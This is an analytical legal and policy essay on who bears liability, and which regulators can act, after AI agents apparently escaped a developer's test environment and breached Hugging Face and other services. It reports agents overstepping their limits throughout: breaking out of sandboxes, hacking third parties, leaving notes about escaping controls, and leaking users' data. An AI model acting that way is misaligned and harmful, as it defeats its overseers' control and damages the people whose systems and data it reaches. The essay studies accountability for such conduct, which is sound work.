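A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser assistant can shop for its users, has raised the related question of who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Amazon won an injunction at first. But by August a court had concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a navigational aid, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). This could protect developers when a customer sends an agent somewhere. It would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI was running its own agents and no customer had sent them. The cases also differ because no person chose Hugging Face as a destination, while a shopper who uses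 Perplexity's assistant has chosen to visit Amazon.

### If an employee had done it

If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to steal exam answers, the tester could go to prison. OpenAI could in theory be guilty too, because federal law can hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. But a commenter on the online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that prosecutors would rarely charge a company over one junior employee's isolated crime. Another commenter replies that the employee would still face prosecution and lose access to the company's equipment.

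With an AI agent, this reasoning fails at the first step because there is no guilty employee whose intention the law could attribute to the company. There is also nobody to imprison or dismiss. The developer can retire the model, as OpenAI did with its prototype, but the developer decides whether to do so.

Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary model review, also told the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It did not change what prosecutors have to prove. The FBI was alerted to the July attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), but no federal charge against OpenAI or its staff appears to have been made public by early December.

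### The investigations and lawsuits so far

The states have been more active. In early August fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). In Washington, Republican Senator Josh Hawley began an investigation in September, as Axios reported.

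Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. The suit relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone or something else to do so. That wording fits an escaped agent better than the CFAA's does. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

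The January law removes an excuse but does not create liability. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is presumably why it alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group may also have trouble showing that it has the right to sue, because California's hacking law gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer, and LASST's computers were not hacked.

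California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers a whole community. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It also says OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Bonta wants an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the risky practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

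OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has published reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is largely true, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins. But other companies' lapses don't excuse OpenAI's, and none of the other disclosed cases did comparable damage.

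The nuisance claim has a precedent in California, where local governments sued makers of lead paint on the same theory and won. That case began in 2000, and the companies didn't settle until 2019. Nobody has announced a settlement over the Hugging Face incident.

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, does not appear to have sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and said it was "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. The New York Sun reported that he supports consequences for developers but is wary of a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or terminate a model during a loss of control. His caution deserves some weight because his company was the victim, but the company also works with the large developers and hosts thousands of open models, so it has its own reasons to dislike a government power to shut models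 down.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused foreseeable harm as a result. Before July, OpenAI could argue that nobody expected a model to attack another company to pass a test.

That argument was already weak. The paper introducing the hacking test, published on 11 May with OpenAI staff among its authors, reported that agents looked for weaknesses beyond the ones they had to exploit. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's secret codes, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through a different flaw. Mythos had also posted on public web pages without instruction after its breakout in Anthropic's April test (Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*). Using the wrong flaw inside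 a test is very different from stealing from another company, but OpenAI's own alerts in June and July showed agents leaving the test itself.

Since July, no developer can plausibly claim to be surprised, so the argument will be about which precautions are reasonable. OpenAI may cite the industry's usual practice, which is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs then had none. A court could likewise find that the whole industry's sandboxes were too weak.

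A negligence suit by Hugging Face could fail because courts often reject such claims when the losses are purely financial, such as staff time and the cost of forensic experts. The CFAA lets victims recover these costs, but Hugging Face would have to prove intentional access, and the act doesn't allow civil suits over the negligent design of software. Some other victims may have stronger claims. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, who might be able to sue for loss of privacy.

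### Liability without fault

Courts sometimes impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which means the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The classic example is blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

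Testing a frontier model's hacking skills without filters is uncommon, but stealing code and passwords is not physical harm, so the doctrine would fit better if an agent hacked a hospital or a power network. The condition about reasonable care raises the disagreement between Klonick and Salib again. Negligence is the right claim if OpenAI neglected a basic security precaution, since ordinary care would have prevented the attack, but the case for strict liability is much stronger if capable agents keep getting past good barriers.

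*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, written soon after OpenAI's disclosure, goes further. It proposes treating whoever deploys a model as if they had done everything the model does. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face itself, and its liability would be criminal as well as civil.

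The best objection to the criminal part came from a commenter who wrote that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The proposal's author answers that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that the usual punishment would be a fine. But civil damages can already take a company's money, so it is not obvious what the criminal label adds. Other commenters worry that developers would become too cautious, or would hand dangerous models to thinly funded subsidiaries that could go bankrupt.

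Strict civil liability has a considerable advantage over negligence because it gives developers a reason to look for dangers. A negligence rule, like a duty to report, can discourage a developer from looking, because a plaintiff can use what it finds. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains by finding the danger before it causes harm.

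### Why a developer may still take too little care

Lawsuits make a developer careful only to the extent that it expects to pay for the harm. Suppose an escape would do $100 million of damage to other people, the developer expects to pay for only 30% of that damage, and a better sandbox would cost it $4 million a year.

| | Existing sandbox | Better sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per year | $0 | $4 million |
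| Yearly chance of an escape | 10% | 2% |
| Expected harm to others | $10 million | $2 million |
| **Total cost to society** | **$10 million** | **$6 million** |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| **Total cost to the developer** | **$3 million** | **$4.6 million** |

The better sandbox saves society $4 million a year, but it costs the developer $1.6 million more than doing nothing. The developer would break even only if it expected to pay for half the harm.

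Developers will probably pay for less than all the damage their systems cause. Some victims never find out who attacked them, or that anyone did. Others know but don't sue because they want to keep a good relationship with the developer. In the worst cases, the damage would exceed what any company could pay. If an agent did $1 trillion of damage, a developer worth $100 billion could pay for at most a tenth of it.

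The example leaves out OpenAI's other losses, which included damage to its own network and reputation. In August it also announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems. Such losses encourage a company to be more careful, especially shortly before a stock market listing. But they depend on publicity, which a company can sometimes avoid by keeping quiet.

In principle a court could correct the shortfall with punitive damages. If victims recover only 30% of the harm on average, multiplying each award by about 3.3 would restore the developer's full incentive to prevent harm. But California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. A court also could not multiply an award enough to make up for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

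### Could insurers act as regulators?

Insurers could do some of a regulator's work. A company that insured a developer against escapes would have a reason to inspect its sandboxes and charge more for weak ones. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to make such insurance compulsory. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his plan as a combination of strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Punitive damages would cover risks too large to insure. A developer would pay heavily for a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, because nobody could collect after the disaster itself.

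This is probably the best argument for relying on courts, but it needs new legislation. Someone would also have to measure the capabilities that determine how much insurance a developer must buy, which seems like a job for CAISI or another public tester.

Parts of the insurance market have been moving away from covering harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some kinds of business policy. Insurers have little past data from which to price an escape, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. A rich developer whose policy excludes escapes has to pay for the harm itself, which may make it more careful, but a start-up's victims may get nothing.

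### Which of the five powers courts have

Courts are best at penalising. They can award damages, take away profits and impose civil penalties without proof of a crime. The amounts depend heavily on how a judge counts violations. California's penalties would come to about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, but they could be enormous if each person OpenAI misled counted separately.

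Courts can also investigate, with more power than METR and Redwood Research had under their agreement with OpenAI. Frazier and colleagues note that the two groups first had two days and then six for their unpaid investigation, and that its scope excluded the company's culture and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A judge can compel documents and testimony on all of this, but the process takes time. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A settlement could also end the case before the public sees the evidence.

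If a plaintiff shows an urgent danger, a judge can issue a temporary stop order within a day or so. But the plaintiff has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know during the attack. An injunction is more useful for preventing the next escape. LASST and California both want one, and it could require OpenAI to isolate its tests and pay for outside audits for years. However, it would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have no technical staff to check whether the new sandbox worked.

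Courts have no general power to test models, and nobody has to tell them about a dangerous one. Before an escape, usually nobody has been injured, so there is no case. No court had any reason to know about the warning signs at OpenAI in June.

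## What can the European Union's AI Act do?

The European Union's AI Office has some version of all five oversight powers, and no American body has all five. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But the Act mostly regulates products on the European market, and a model that escapes during a test may never reach that market.

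### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, apply only to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could do large-scale harm across the EU. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests.

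The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It can consider how autonomously the model works and which tools the model can use. This is an advantage over California's law, which is based only on computing power.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the risks, which include loss of control and cyber offence according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It must secure the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. It must also report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in *Serious incident reporting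 under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

### What the AI Office can order

The office usually starts with a request for information. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office can also evaluate a model itself, either when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or further access, including to the source code.

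If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

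These orders would be a slow way to end an escape. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop a test in California. An order to reduce a risk fits better, but the office first has to evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern, which would take far longer than the July attack did. The office's strength is its leverage, since a company that wants to keep selling to some 450 million Europeans has good reason to do what the office asks, even about models it doesn't sell there.

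In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It also banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

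None of this affects escapes much, because enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. In the Omnibus, the Commission also proposed putting the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office now enforces the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules for those systems, so it can examine a company's model and products together.

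### Was the Hugging Face incident a "serious incident"?

The Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) applies this definition to the break-in. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch see no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights, although the leaked images of 53 ChatGPT users might raise the question if any of those users live in the EU. That leaves harm to property, but in this part of the Act "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, then, the definition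 did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in, the most serious known escape.

The Act's definition of a serious incident fits badly because its drafters wrote it for AI systems rather than AI models. Under the Act, a model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a set-up that people can use for some purpose, with a model as one of its components. The original proposal covered only systems. Legislators added the rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they reused the existing definition without adapting it.

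Requiring reports only after harm makes some sense for a system with a fixed purpose, because the regulator wants to know whether the product fails in use. A single model can power thousands of products, though, and the most useful report about it may describe a new ability or a failed control that has not hurt anyone yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "an early warning system" as one aim of incident reporting. But the guidance covers only high-risk systems, and reports required only after a death or a wrecked building give little early warning.

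The Commission has tried to fix this through interpretation. Its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the guidelines cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

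The word doesn't show that an attack on a third party counts, because a model that copies out its own weights is still breaching its developer's security. The rule's purpose, which is to tell regulators about dangers that only the developer can see, better supports that conclusion. EU courts regularly interpret laws by their purpose and context as well as their wording. Neither the guidelines nor the Code of Practice, which uses similar language, binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and it says it will follow its own interpretation.

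Even under the narrow reading, the AI Office might have received a useful warning. The hijacked internal service that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July looks a lot like a breach of the company's own infrastructure. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report filed at that deadline, on 10 July, would have reached the AI Office the day before the agents started compromising Hugging Face.

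### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of models with systemic risk, lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; cyber offence; and loss of control.

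The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike the American state laws, it covers this risk even when nobody has been injured. Its cyber category includes automated discovery of software flaws and automated attacks, the capabilities OpenAI was testing for. Under the chapter, developers should also guard against models that might steal their own weights, for instance by running them in sandboxes. The chapter is one of the few official texts to mention sandboxes, but they are meant to protect the weights rather than other companies.

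The time a developer has to submit a first report depends on what its model's involvement led to, and starts when the developer learns of that involvement.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

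The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so its first report was due under the Code by 25 July, ten days earlier than California's law would have required.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on that list.

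A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act, but it must show its compliance another way and hasn't accepted the Code's deadlines. When Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's service, Meta could have argued that "without undue delay" meant more than five days. Signatories can expect "increased trust" from the Commission, which plans to focus on whether they follow the Code.

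### Does the Act reach a model that never leaves the company?

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and separately excludes models that exist only for scientific research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers read the research exemption as putting testing out of the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the Act is weakest in testing, the stage at which the July escape began.

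The exclusion for testing has an exception for tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data. OpenAI was running a simulation that failed, so the exception doesn't fit well, even with an agent on the open internet. It would fit UK AISI's test better, since the institute connected its agents to the live internet on purpose.

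According to the Act's preamble, the duties should also not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines draw the converse conclusion that a company has placed a model on the market if it uses the model internally in a way that is essential to its services or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of a chatbot's code might meet the first condition, and an agent that takes personal data from a European's account might meet the second. In the agent's case, a court could well object that an unintended break-in is not an "internal process".

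There are two other ways to bring an unreleased model under the Act. One is to argue that the duties begin during development. The Act requires developers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it, and the guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. Bastians and Herbosch mention authors who conclude that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. This argument would cover a future product but not a research prototype that nobody plans to sell.

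The guidelines also treat everything a developer later builds from the same main training run as one model, so GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off was still the same model. The Commission could arguably treat a research prototype as part of a model already on sale if both came from the same run, although the guidelines do not address this case directly.

The incident could also fall under the Act through a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. OpenAI had released Sol publicly on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributed only indirectly, so Sol's part in the attack was probably enough. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol brought the incident under the Act, the report had to cover the prototype too, because a report that left out the main attacker would be useless.

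They also point out that the Act requires adversarial testing, so a developer can hardly claim that its test falls outside the law because safeguards were reduced. That seems right for Sol, which was already on sale when the break-in happened. But the developer of a model with no planned release can answer that the duty to test never applied to that model.

The case for covering the July incident is fairly good, but it depends on when Sol was released. If OpenAI had launched Sol a week later, or had tested the prototype alone, it would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident. Bastians and Herbosch suggest extending the reporting duty to purely internal models whenever the impact in the EU is foreseeable and substantial. They doubt that the current text allows this, so it would probably require another amendment.

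### What the AI Office has done about the escapes

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not report an attack in May on RubyGems, a public registry of code packages for the programming language Ruby. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI's agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers revealed this in September. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

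OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German wiki into a message board, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The law is vague enough to allow that reading, which is a good reason for the Commission to specify which attacks and near misses count as serious incidents.

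Bastians and Herbosch would also reward companies for reporting. Aviation authorities protect people who report safety problems from some penalties, and the AI Office could offer something milder by treating developers who report everything as acting in good faith. This would be sensible for near misses, but it should not protect a company that resumed a dangerous test after a warning, because the Act is meant to prevent such carelessness.

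The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the office asked how developers of the most advanced models stop people or AI from stealing them. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor their models after release. In October, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin.

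By then the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, says the office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

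Senator Blumenthal had asked OpenAI for much the same list in September. He could only write a letter, whereas the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. That power matters because a company's first account can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. Neither company appears to have received a fine or an order by early December.

Virkkunen is too confident that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, a view reported in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The AI Office had to learn about RubyGems from outsiders, and its power over unreleased models depends on arguments that no court has tested.

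The AI Office has more expertise than one might expect from a new regulator. Before its powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and can draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency. Forty people is still not many to check the sandboxes of every leading developer in the world, especially as most of those sandboxes are in the United States.

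The office is also consulting experts about "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If that means placing evaluators inside companies, the evaluators could inspect the test set-up as well as the model.

### How much risk reduction is enough?

Just Security objected in the spring that the Act requires developers to reduce risks without specifying by how much, by what means or how to measure the result. The Code does not fully resolve this, because each signatory must define its own levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, explain why, and hold back if the risk is too high. The AI Office can challenge those choices, but a company that sets itself a low standard and meets it will be hard to punish. Two developers could run the same hacking test behind very different barriers and both claim to comply.

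The objection to detailed standards is that they would soon be out of date. Arnold and Llerena similarly expect the incidents worth reporting to change as people learn which capabilities matter. Containment changes at least as fast, and a developer might treat a completed but outdated checklist as proof that its sandbox was safe. The EU also has a poor record of writing technical standards on time, and the European Parliament and Council gave such delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

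This is a good reason not to specify a perfect sandbox, but only a weak reason to avoid setting any minimum standard. A rule could require developers to check the network before a hacking test, watch the agents while it runs, and stop when one gets past a barrier. Such a rule would not quickly become outdated, and it would have covered both the internet connections left open by mistake and OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July.

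The Commission could put such a minimum into its guidelines without going back to the European Parliament. Guidelines don't bind companies directly, but developers would learn from them what the AI Office will look for when it decides whom to fine. They would have less effect on a prototype that never reaches the European market, since its developer could still argue that the Act doesn't cover it.

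## Who has authority when an incident crosses borders?

When an AI system escapes across a border, the victims' country usually has the least power to act, even though it has the strongest reason to. It can charge the people responsible under its own hacking law, but those people, their logs and the means of shutting the system down may all be abroad. OpenAI's agents have already put two countries in roughly this position by breaching an Australian government health portal and turning a German wiki into a message board. Cybercrime treaties help police exchange evidence, but no major treaty requires governments to warn each other that a model has escaped.

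### One break-in, three countries

Suppose an American company tests a model on computers it rents in Norway, and the model's agents break into a manufacturer's servers in Japan. All three countries could apply their hacking laws. Norway and Japan would rely on territorial jurisdiction, a state's authority over what happens in its territory, because the agents ran in Norway and the break-in happened in Japan. Most countries claim jurisdiction over a crime if an important part of it took place in their territory. The United States also has authority over the company because it is American.

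Enforcing those laws is harder. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the world court of the time let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas, because the harm occurred on a Turkish ship. But the judges also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. So Japanese police can't search a Norwegian data centre without Norway's permission, even if they have a strong case.

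| | Norway (computers) | United States (company) | Japan (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand logs | Court order or search at the data centre | Subpoena or warrant, including for data the company keeps abroad | Only the victim's own logs, unless the others help |
| Order a stop | Police could seize or disconnect the machines | Court injunction or export-control order | Could block the traffic on Japanese networks |
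| Prosecute | If somebody intended the access | If somebody intended the access | The same, but would also need extradition |

Norway could stop the attack fastest but would know the least about it, because the data centre's owner knows the developer only as a customer that uses a lot of electricity. The Commerce Department would have a better legal basis than it had in July, because a company that runs its model in Norway has probably sent the weights there, which is an export.

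A fourth country might also suffer. If the break-in stopped a factory in Thailand that depends on the Japanese servers, Thailand could rely on the effects doctrine, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. An American court used it in 1945 against foreign aluminium companies that had agreed abroad to restrict production. That ruling required an intention to affect American imports, and there would be no such intention in an accidental escape. Later versions require the effect to be direct, substantial and foreseeable, so they would fit an escape better.

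### Getting the evidence

Japan would normally ask for the company's logs through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. This process is slow; a review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001, speeds up evidence sharing among its roughly 80 members, which include all three countries in the example. Each member must have a contact point that works around the clock. Japan could ask the United States to make the company preserve its logs while US authorities process a full request for them. The convention also lets police obtain data directly from a company in another member country if the company lawfully agrees, so a cooperative developer could send Japan its logs the same day.

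The convention helps less if the attack was an accident, because members only have to criminalise intentional access. They must also hold a company liable when poor supervision lets someone commit a crime for its benefit, but the offender has to be "a natural person acting under its authority", which an AI agent is not. A country may also be able to refuse to share evidence if the act is not a crime under its own law. In practice, the police would probably get some help at first, because an escaped agent looks like an ordinary hacker until somebody works out where it came from.

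A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, has much the same limits. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it takes effect once 40 countries have ratified it. Its main advantage is that China and Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign then.

Britain can get some American data faster, because since 2022 its authorities have been able to send orders directly to American communications and cloud companies. The orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, so they would be little use for investigating an American developer.

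### Must a state stop attacks from its own territory?

If Norway refused to help, Japan could argue that Norway was breaking international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters. The judges found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court said every state has a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

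Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to hacking. Japan and Norway think it does. The United States and Britain have said they don't see enough state practice to establish a binding rule, and a UN group of experts included the idea in 2015 only as a voluntary norm. Even its supporters limit the duty to attacks that a state knows about, or perhaps should know about. In July, it would not have required the United States to do anything before OpenAI identified its own agents, and by then the attack was over.

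The duty would be most useful for warnings. If a government learned that a model on its territory was attacking hospitals abroad, *Corfu Channel* would support a reasonable argument that it had to tell someone. But a government with no duty to receive reports from developers can avoid learning of such attacks, and so avoid having to warn anyone, which gives it a slightly perverse reason not to ask.

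A state is more directly responsible when it runs the test itself, because international law attributes the acts of a government body to the state. The agents' actions in the British government's test probably breached no other country's rights. But if the agents had broken into a foreign ministry, Britain could not have blamed a private company.

### When there is no operator to order

Suppose a company publishes its model's weights, and an unknown person downloads them and uses them to run agents on rented computers in several countries. The company can't recall the weights or see what the copies are doing. A subpoena to the company would produce the training records but no logs of the attack. If the person meant the agents to hack, ordinary criminal law applies once the police find that person. But an arrest might not stop the agents if they had copied the model to other machines by then.

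Police would then have to treat the model more or less like a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, one of the largest botnets, and later used Emotet's own update system to remove the software from victims' machines. They did this without the operators' cooperation, but only after about two years of investigation.

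A frontier model is easier to find than Emotet in one respect, because it needs many expensive chips, most of which are in data centres with a known owner and address. Each country could order the data centres in its territory to shut the copies down. This works only if every country with suitable computers takes part, and it gets harder as smaller models become better at hacking. It is better to act before the model is published, while governments have only one company to deal with.

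### Britain tests models but cannot compel anyone

UK AISI is one of the best-equipped government testers, but it has no legal power over developers. They work with it voluntarily, and British regulators cannot test a model before release or block a dangerous one, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) pointed out in September in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The institute can test by agreement and end its own tests, but it has none of the other oversight powers. Its directors can do little more than brief the government, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in November when they wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

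Voluntary access has worked fairly well. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's access, which depends on developers' goodwill, has come under threat. A developer that dislikes the institute's findings can stop sending models.

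The human rights committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a single regulator that can punish companies. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it also objects that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models. Speakers at an event in Parliament a week earlier called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

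In November, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, came closer to addressing escapes. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop, and enforceable containment for models in training or internal use. Of the official documents discussed so far, it most plainly lists containment inside the company as something to fix.

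The government is seeking international agreement first. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that common principles should come before a British AI bill, and there is no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its reply to the human rights committee, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister answering for the government in April, had likewise said in *Artificial Intelligence* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, but a model that escapes during a test has not reached that point.

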